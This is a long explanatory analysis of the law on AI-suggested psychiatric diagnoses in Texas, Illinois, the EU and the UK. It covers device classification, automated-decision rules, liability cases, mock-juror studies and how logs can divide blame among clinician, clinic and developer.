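In Texas, practitioners must review AI-created records under the Texas Medical Board's medical-records standards. The statute doesn't set a minimum review time or require the practitioner to repeat the assessment. A psychiatrist who reads a suggested depression label for ten seconds and signs the record has arguably reviewed it, but she could still have missed an error.

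The Texas attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $250,000 if someone knowingly used protected health information for financial gain. Licensing bodies can suspend or revoke the licence of anyone who breaks the law three or more times. A second Texas law, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Holland & Knight (2025), sets broader rules for AI. Both laws require providers to tell patients when they use AI, according to *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* by TAFP, the state's family doctors' association.

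SB 1188 also requires that parents be able to get immediate and complete access to their child's electronic record unless another law or a court order restricts it. If software writes "possible borderline personality disorder" in a 15-year-old's record, her parents could therefore read it before her psychiatrist has discussed it with her. The law also directs state agencies to ensure that decision tools built into record systems to assist with treatment decisions include the patient's biological sex. Because such a tool then has an input that measures sex, the federal duty to reduce the risk of discrimination applies.

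The Illinois law is harder to apply. A therapist may use AI for administrative work and for "supplementary support", which includes preparing client records and therapy notes. An AI scribe that drafts "patient reports three weeks of low mood" is probably acceptable if the client has consented. If it adds "major depressive disorder", the therapist could argue that this is only a draft note. But a regulator could reply that the software has detected a mental state, which the law forbids even if a therapist reviews the result. A depression score based on a client's voice looks even more clearly forbidden.

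The Illinois definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so these detailed limits don't seem to apply to psychiatrists. A psychologist and a psychiatrist in the same Chicago clinic could therefore face different rules when using the same software. If the clinic can't configure the software separately for each profession, switching off suggested diagnoses for everyone is the safest choice.

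A company that offers Illinois residents a psychiatric diagnosis from a chatbot, with no licensed professional involved, probably breaks the Illinois law. The conditions on diagnosis in Texas's SB 1188 apply to practitioners, so they wouldn't cover a company doing the same thing there.

Illinois's professional licensing department can investigate suspected violations and sets the penalty after a hearing, according to Bill Sponsor (2025). A bill published by the Illinois General Assembly would create a limited exemption for clinical research, but clinics can't rely on it unless it becomes law.

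### How the EU classifies diagnostic software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis. Unlike US law, it does not exclude software whose reasoning a clinician can check, so software that produces a ranked list of disorders would be a medical device in Germany even if it showed the evidence for each one.

The regulation's Rule 11 sets the risk class. Software that provides information used for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A supplier of a simple depression screen can make a reasonable case for class IIa. That case is much weaker for software that suggests a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, because a wrong label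 can lead to years of unnecessary lithium or antipsychotics.

European guidance on the regulation includes an example from mental health. Cognitive therapy software belongs in class III if it diagnoses a patient and uses the result to adapt its own treatment of depression, but it can be in class IIa if a specialist chooses the therapy based on the diagnosis.

In all three classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. Only makers of ordinary class I products can declare their own compliance. Under transitional rules, some older diagnostic software may remain on sale as class I until the end of 2028 if the maker hasn't changed it significantly. A buyer offered a class I diagnostic tool should ask which rule allows it to be sold as class I. National authorities can order unsafe or non-compliant devices off the market.

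### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. AI that proposes psychiatric diagnoses will nearly always be high-risk, because Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation puts it in class IIa or above, and devices in those classes need that assessment.

The EU has postponed the duties for these devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. AI systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to them directly. Suppliers preparing for 2028 should therefore follow that proposal.

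Since August 2026, providers of intake chatbots have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules divide responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the clinic. Under Article 14, the provider must design the software so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the result. Under Article 26, the clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the software and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

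Besides a way to reject a suggested diagnosis of schizophrenia, the psychiatrist therefore needs to know which patients the developer tested the system on, see what the suggestion is based on and be free to disagree. She also needs enough time. The Act has no explicit requirement for this, but "support" ought to include it. A clinic that gives one psychiatrist 260 labels to review in an afternoon would find it hard to argue that it supports her.

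The EU AI Act's approach to automation bias may be too optimistic, since even training didn't prevent it in the trial in Pakistan. A provider could satisfy Article 14 by warning users about automation bias, even if the warning had no measurable effect. Testing whether reviewers catch deliberately inserted errors would be better evidence that the oversight works, but the Act doesn't require it.

The EU AI Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision covers a separate list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. Patients can't use it for software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Providers and clinics that break the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies).

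### Whether a diagnostic score is a decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR also protects European patients. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Suppliers of diagnostic software can easily answer that the software only produces a score and the clinician makes the decision.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored someone whom a lender then refused a loan. The Court rejected the agency's argument that the lender had made the decision.

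The Court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. A poor score nearly always led to a refusal, so the score itself had a significant effect. The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score it hadn't calculated, while the agency that could explain the score would owe her no explanation.

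Whether this reaches a diagnostic score depends on how the clinic uses it:

- **A psychiatrist interviews the patient and treats the score as one piece of evidence.** Article 22 shouldn't apply, because the psychiatrist makes a real decision.
- **Software sends everyone below a threshold to a self-help course, and nobody looks at the individual cases.** Article 22 probably applies even without *SCHUFA*, if patients lose access to therapy as a result.
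- **Clinicians sign off each label but accept nearly all of them.** This is the closest match to *SCHUFA*, since a human formally decides but the score settles the result.

There are good arguments against extending the judgment this far. The case concerned a score used to decide whether to enter into a contract, whereas a diagnosis is an assessment of someone's health. The gap is also smaller in medicine because a clinic usually decides how to use patients' data and hires the supplier to process it, so the patient can demand an explanation from the clinic. The comparison is stronger when a company collects patients' answers through its own app and sends clinics only the result, as the credit agency did with its score.

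A high acceptance rate doesn't prove over-reliance, since the tool may be accurate. A clinic will have a much better defence if it can show what its clinicians thought before they saw the score. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* probably covers a label that clinicians approve automatically and that determines a patient's care, but probably not one that only prompts a phone call.

If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, the clinic needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the decision for reasons of substantial public interest, because a diagnosis is based on health data. The patient must be able to give her own view, contest the result and have a person intervene. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice added that people can ask for an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Such an explanation would be difficult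 to give if the supplier doesn't know why its LLM proposed a diagnosis such as bipolar disorder.

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine organisations up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Patients can also go to court. They have a separate right to have an inaccurate label corrected, whether or not the decision was automated.

### The UK's device and data rules

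Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 regulations based on older EU law. Software that gives a diagnosis by itself, or supplies the decisive information for one, is generally in class IIa and needs an independent body's approval. Other diagnostic software can fall into class I, where the maker certifies it without outside review. Limbic announced in 2023 that its chatbot, which takes referrals for NHS Talking Therapies, had class IIa certification.

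The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in 2025. Under this guidance, a product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing depression, and its functions are complex enough. Device law would cover an AI system that analyses someone's answers and proposes an anxiety disorder, but normally not an app that displays a fixed leaflet about anxiety. The maker can't avoid device law by calling the product a wellness app if its advertising promises a diagnosis.

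NHS England takes a similar view in its guidance on ambient scribes. Plain transcription may not make a scribe a medical device, but using generative AI to summarise the consultation probably does. This distinction is sensible because a summary can change a patient's "low" to "depression".

Makers must register medical devices with the MHRA before selling them in Great Britain. Since June 2025, they have also had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents. In England, NHS organisations that introduce clinical software must meet a safety standard called DCB0160. It requires a clinical safety officer to oversee a record of the hazards and how the organisation controls them. The hazards recorded should include false entries on a patient's problem list.

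UK rules on automated decisions changed in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The new test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act relaxed the rules for many automated decisions, but significant ones that use health data still generally need explicit consent or a basis in law. *SCHUFA* was decided after Brexit, so it doesn't bind UK courts, though they may consider it. The new wording could lead to the same result, because a clinician who approves every label without reading it isn't meaningfully involved.

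The device rules may change too. The MHRA has said it intends to move more software out of class I. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in health care, which took evidence until February 2026 to inform a new framework. The commission can only advise, so its recommendations don't change suppliers' current duties.

### What professional bodies expect

Professional codes bind individual clinicians even on points the law doesn't cover. The American Psychological Association's ethics code covered automated diagnosis long before LLMs existed. Psychologists must choose automated scoring and interpretation services based on evidence that they are valid, and they remain responsible for how they interpret and use the results. They must also have enough information to support any diagnostic statement they make. A psychologist who signs a PTSD diagnosis after reading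 only the software's summary may therefore break the code even if the diagnosis is correct.

The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI in health service psychology advises psychologists to tell patients about the AI they use, obtain informed consent, protect patients' data and check for bias and errors. The American Psychiatric Association's 2024 position statement supports AI that assists psychiatrists without replacing their judgement.

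In the UK, the General Medical Council expects doctors to remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. It regulates doctors, so a psychiatrist who seriously breaches its standards can lose their licence. A professional association can usually only discipline or expel its members, although a US licensing board may adopt the association's code or use it to judge a clinician's conduct.

These standards all put the final responsibility on the clinician, which is reasonable only if the clinician has a real chance to check the label. None of them limits how many labels one person should review in an hour.

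### One tool in Texas, Germany and England

Suppose a company sells an LLM that transcribes a first appointment, reads the patient's notes and gives the psychiatrist a ranked list of possible disorders, quoting the evidence for and against each. The psychiatrist chooses a diagnosis, and the software can't write one into the record. Clinics in Houston, Hamburg and Leeds want to use it, and the Houston clinic accepts Medicare.

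| | Houston | Hamburg | Leeds (NHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Probably none, if the tool meets the FDA's four criteria | A notified body's certificate, for class IIa or higher | A UKCA or accepted CE mark, and MHRA registration |
| Human review | The psychiatrist must review the records AI creates | A real decision by the psychiatrist keeps the tool outside Article 22. The AI Act's oversight duties are due in August 2028 | Meaningful human involvement, plus the NHS safety standard |
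| Telling patients | The psychiatrist must disclose the use of AI for diagnosis | The clinic must explain how it uses their data | The same as in Hamburg |
| Bias | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | The provider must examine its data for bias once the AI Act's duties apply | The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination and requires public bodies to consider equality |

The company should start with the German requirements, because they are the most demanding. Great Britain will accept devices certified under the EU regulation until at least June 2030, so the company can use the same certificate to supply the product in Leeds. The certificate won't satisfy the Texas rules, which concern what the psychiatrist does, but the test results behind it would help the Houston clinic check for bias.

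The company can't easily keep all the records in one place, so separate storage for each region is simpler. SB 1188 requires Texas clinics to store their electronic health records physically in the US or its territories. The company would need a lawful way under the EU or UK GDPR to transfer records from Hamburg or Leeds to the same servers. German law also sets security requirements for cloud services that handle health data, including an attestation known as C5.

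If the company added a setting that recorded the highest-ranked disorder automatically, the software in Houston would probably become a medical device without FDA authorisation. The psychiatrist there would break Texas law if she didn't review the entry. In Hamburg, the notified body might have to assess the change. The clinic would also need explicit consent or a specific legal basis if the label determined a patient's care before anyone had checked it. In Leeds, the same use would come under the UK's limits on automated decisions, and the clinical safety officer would have to reassess the hazards. All three clinics should keep the setting switched off, and their contracts should prevent the company from turning it on in an update.

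## Deciding who answers for a wrong diagnosis

When software contributes to a wrong psychiatric label, responsibility can fall on the clinician who signed it, the clinic that chose the software and the developer that built it. Someone also has to tell the patient what happened.

| Duty | Who has it | Example of a failure | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional care | The clinician | Accepting "bipolar disorder" without asking about past mania | A licensing body, or a court in a negligence claim |
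| Choosing and monitoring tools | The clinic or hospital | Using a tool on teenagers when its developer tested it only on adults | A health-care regulator, or a court in a negligence claim |
| Supplying a safe product | The developer | Releasing an update that drops the word "no" from notes | A device regulator, or a court in a product liability claim |
| Explaining the error | The clinician and the clinic | Correcting the record without telling the patient | A licensing body or health-care regulator |

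One error can breach all four duties or none. A careful psychiatrist using well-tested software can still get a diagnosis wrong, in which case the patient should get an explanation but probably won't get compensation.

The duty to explain varies between countries. In England, providers have a legal duty of candour, which covers incidents that cause psychological harm lasting at least 28 days. German doctors must tell patients about signs of a treatment error if the patient asks or her health is at risk. In the US, professional ethics call for disclosure, and most states stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence. Fewer protect an admission of fault, which gives doctors a reason to say less. Doctors also need to know what went wrong before they can explain it, and Rebecca Green's urologist never fully established that.

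### What a patient has to prove

In both the US and Germany, a patient who sues for negligence must generally prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, breached it, and injured her as a result (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). US juries usually choose between experts hired by each side, while German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

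The strongest claims involve physical harm. Suppose a psychiatrist accepts a suggested bipolar label without asking about mania, and the patient takes lithium for years and loses kidney function. The injury is measurable, and the records will show who prescribed the drug. The patient still has to prove that a competent psychiatrist would have asked about mania, and that her answers would have led to a different diagnosis.

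Most false labels would make weaker negligence cases. A wrong diagnosis isn't negligent in itself, because a psychiatrist only has to meet the standard of a competent colleague. Clinicians agreed so little about major depression in the DSM-5 field trials that a defence lawyer could easily find an expert who would have made the same diagnosis. Negligence is easier to prove if the psychiatrist skipped a step. For example, few experts would defend diagnosing bipolar disorder without asking about mania.

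The harm can also emerge too late for the patient to sue. In Texas, a patient normally has two years from the error. In England, the patient has three years from the injury, or from when they knew or should have known about it. A patient wrongly labelled bipolar may go ten years without a manic episode before anyone questions the diagnosis.

Even if a patient sues in time, the law may not compensate her losses. English courts generally award nothing for distress in a negligence claim unless the claimant develops a recognised psychiatric illness. They also often restrict claims for purely financial losses, such as a higher life insurance premium. Expert witnesses are expensive, so a lawyer who gets paid only after winning may turn down a claim about stigma.

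In the EU and UK, data protection law may offer a better route. The GDPR allows compensation for non-material damage, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that this damage doesn't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness. The patient must still prove that the clinic broke the GDPR, which is difficult if the record accurately shows what a doctor believed. HIPAA doesn't give US patients a right to sue.

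### The court cases so far

No court seems to have ruled on a psychiatric label proposed by AI, and no pending lawsuit about one is publicly known. There are few legal precedents for medical AI of any kind, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

The most useful decided case is about heart screening. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, had a set of tests at an Alabama clinic. Software from HeartWise classified his heart ultrasound measurements as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition, and his widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors.

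In 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, reproduced by Justia). Under the licensing agreement, the company entered the data and produced a report, while the doctors interpreted it and made the diagnosis. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, gives this division of work as the reason the developer escaped liability. But the patient's widow hadn't alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate rules, and her experts hadn't testified that the programme was badly designed. A patient with that evidence might have got further, so the ruling is less reassuring for developers than Bettelheim's account suggests.

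The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise. The company had promised in its brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and the court found substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's claims. A supplier could face a similar fraud claim if it advertises fast, accurate psychiatric diagnosis but states in its contract that the software never diagnoses anyone.

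The negligence claims against the clinic and doctors also went back to the lower court for procedural reasons. The widow's own cardiologist had blamed the clinic, not HeartWise, for using a programme designed for people in their fifties on a man of 29.

A pending case may show how courts will treat chatbots that advise patients directly. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports that a Florida man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lung. US courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product for liability purposes, though in a preliminary ruling in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

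### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, patients in the EU should find it easier to get compensation from developers. The revised Product Liability Directive makes developers liable for harm from a defective product even if they weren't careless. It covers stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software that a clinic already uses by then therefore stays under the old rules, unless a later update changes it substantially.

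Member states have until the same day to put the directive into national law. Austria looks certain to be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government still hadn't sent its bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so Austrian patients may have to wait for the new law or persuade a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive. The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where it is unclear whether software alone is a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

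Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or the law requires. One wrong label won't prove a defect, because every diagnostic tool makes mistakes. The evidence would be much stronger if the software had labelled healthy people as ill far more often than the supplier's published figures indicated.

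The patient must also have suffered damage that the directive covers. This includes personal injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which the preamble defines as certified harm that affects someone's general health and could require treatment. A patient who develops depression after a false schizophrenia label might qualify, but one who is only embarrassed wouldn't. A patient claiming psychological harm could therefore need another psychiatric diagnosis to get compensation. Kidney damage from unnecessary lithium counts as an ordinary injury.

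The rules on evidence may help patients most. If a patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, such as test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
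- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The summary that named a sender as "Health Hospital" in "Health City" would be a good example of an obvious malfunction. If a patient has established a defect and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the patient only has to show that it is likely. The preamble lists having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as one example of such difficulty. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

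A supplier might argue that a diagnosis is only information, which isn't a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The argument looks weak for diagnostic software, since the directive expressly covers software and the purpose of diagnostic software is to produce diagnoses.

The developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the psychiatrist should have caught the error. It also can't exclude its liability to her by contract. A licensing agreement like HeartWise's would therefore protect a developer much less in the EU than it did in Alabama.

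National law still governs claims that a clinician or clinic was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

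### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Some legal scholars had predicted that doctors would risk more liability by following unusual AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this prediction with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany.

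Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 248 German doctors | 1,358 German adults |
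|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups judged doctors most harshly for rejecting standard advice. When the advice was non-standard, whether doctors accepted or rejected it made no significant difference to their ratings. The effects are modest, and every average rating is above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find even the lowest-rated decision reasonable.

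Disagreeing with AI looks riskier in radiology, at least when the AI turns out to be right. In an experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient if the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. These figures come from a summary by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI.

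*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) reports that telling mock jurors how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. When the AI had caught a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, support for the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% once jurors learned that half of the AI's positive results were false. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning how often its negative results were wrong cut support from half to a third. A clinic should therefore record its tool's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive labels that are correct, among its own patients. A psychiatrist who overrules software whose positive labels are right only 31% of the time has a much better defence if she can prove that figure.

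The order of review also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes a brain bleed case that the same research team gave to 282 people. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had first read it alone. Penn State notes that the study didn't examine why. Still, the finding gives clinicians a legal reason to record their own opinion before seeing the software's result.

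These experiments may not predict real verdicts, because the participants judged short written cases without a full trial. None of the cases was psychiatric, and none involved a doctor accepting a false diagnosis from software. If the findings apply to real psychiatric cases, they suggest that a psychiatrist will feel safer accepting a plausible label than rejecting it. Fear of lawsuits could then increase the number of false labels.

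### Whether the clinician who signs should take the blame

Many clinicians already expect to be held responsible. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a colleague who trusted the machine and whose patient then died by suicide, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault."

There are good arguments for this view. The psychiatrist, unlike the developer, can ask the patient about things missing from the notes. Patients also benefit when one identifiable person must answer for the diagnosis. And if signing a label carried no responsibility, busy reviewers would have even less reason to check it.

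The opposing argument is that responsibility should match control. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted in Bettelheim's article on mock juries argue that people see the doctor as controlling the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They note that people consistently considered doctors more liable than suppliers, health systems or regulators. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A psychiatrist can't tell from a suggested label whether the developer tested the software on healthy people, and she may not control how many she has to review.

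In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published a framework that gives doctors, developers and health-care organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). In November it called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI harms a patient despite being used as intended. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation or the supplier to answer for harmful errors.

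The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability away from them. Its proposal may also protect them less than it seems to. If the supplier instructs psychiatrists to check every label against the patient's history, a psychiatrist who skips that check hasn't used the software as intended.

The disagreement is about whether the clinician could have caught the error. A sensible rule would hold her responsible for mistakes that a competent colleague would have caught with the same information and time. The clinic should answer for the time and settings it gave her, and the developer for faults she couldn't see. Exempting doctors from all responsibility would go too far, because it would also protect a psychiatrist who never asked about mania.

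### Contracts, insurance and incident reports

Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, says in Tanner (2026), *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that in most US states the health-care provider is still liable when an AI tool harms a patient. He says Utah is considering shared liability. Sharing liability could be fairer to clinicians, but it could leave a patient suing several parties who all blame one another. The usual solution is joint liability, which lets the patient collect the full amount from one party, who can then recover the other parties' shares from them.

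Clinics and suppliers can also divide the cost by contract. An indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses, can work against the clinic if the supplier writes it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets such clauses.

A vague contract clause may not help a clinic recover money from a supplier. Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* describes a dispute between a hospital, Mobile Infirmary, and the company that ran its laboratory, Quest. A patient died after someone allegedly cancelled his blood tests. The hospital settled with his widow and tried to recover money from Quest under their contract. It lost because the contract didn't clearly provide for each side to pay a proportionate share when both were at fault. A contract for diagnostic software should state how the parties will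 divide the cost, and whether this still applies if the clinic settles.

An indemnity also protects a clinic only if the supplier can pay. Small developers can close quickly, as Kintsugi did, so a clinic should ask the supplier for proof of insurance. The AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry insurance. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, already has malpractice insurance.

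Incident reports can protect patients whom compensation doesn't help. Makers of FDA-regulated devices must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. A false label that leads only to stigma isn't a serious injury under these rules, and software outside device law isn't covered. The purchase contract should therefore require the supplier to investigate wrong labels and warn its other customers. US law keeps some reports to patient safety organisations out of court, which may reassure clinics that worry a frank report will help someone sue them.

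### Using the log to divide responsibility

Suppose a woman takes prednisolone, a steroid, for severe asthma. For a week she hardly sleeps, talks constantly and spends far too much. Steroids can cause these symptoms, and the DSM excludes a bipolar diagnosis if a drug explains the episode. The clinic's software nevertheless suggests bipolar disorder, and her psychiatrist accepts the diagnosis. By the time a new doctor discovers the mistake, she has taken lithium for four years and her kidneys are damaged.

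The software's log shows:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Bipolar disorder scored at 81%, above the threshold of 75% |
| 10:02:12 | Warning shown beside the label: "Symptoms began during prednisolone treatment" |
| 10:15:40 | Psychiatrist opens the suggestion |
| 10:27:05 | Psychiatrist accepts it without changes |

The psychiatrist had a clear warning and more than 11 minutes to consider it, so she bears most of the responsibility. Three changes to the log would alter that. The ratings below are judgements, since no court has decided such a case:

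| What the log shows instead | Psychiatrist | Clinic | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning was in a panel that the software keeps closed by default | Some | Little | Most |
| The psychiatrist had 60 labels to review in 30 minutes | Some | Most | Little |
| The score was 62%, and the clinic had lowered the threshold from 75% to 50% | Shared with the clinic | Shared with the psychiatrist | Little |

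The developer is partly responsible for the error if its design hid the warning. If the clinic closed the panel to make the screen tidier, that responsibility falls on the clinic instead. The psychiatrist is partly responsible in either case, because a competent psychiatrist asks about medication before diagnosing bipolar disorder.

Thirty seconds isn't enough to check whether a drug caused the symptoms, and the clinic set the workload. The psychiatrist's position is even stronger if she had complained about the workload in writing. But if no other labels were waiting and she still spent only 30 seconds, the fault would be mainly hers. The log therefore needs to record how many labels were waiting as well as how long she took.

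The clinic's lower threshold matters only because the score was 62%, which was too low for the software to propose the label at the supplier's setting. A score of 81% would have produced the label at either setting, so the clinic's change wouldn't have caused the harm. The psychiatrist still shares the blame for the 62% label because she saw the warning and had time to act on it. The developer would bear more of the blame if it had recommended the lower threshold or let clinics choose one without explaining the risk.

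Suppose a court values the harm at €100,000 and assigns 60% of the blame to the clinic, 20% to the psychiatrist and 20% to the developer. If the software was defective, the patient could claim the full €100,000 from the developer under the new EU rules. National law would determine whether the developer could then recover €80,000 from the clinic and the psychiatrist. The clinic or its insurer would often pay the psychiatrist's share too, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence.

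None of this is possible without the log. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is far too short for a patient who discovers the error after four years. The new directive gives patients three years to claim from when they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. The final limit is usually ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Clinics should keep the log for as long as the medical record, including the software version, the threshold and exactly what the psychiatrist saw on the screen.
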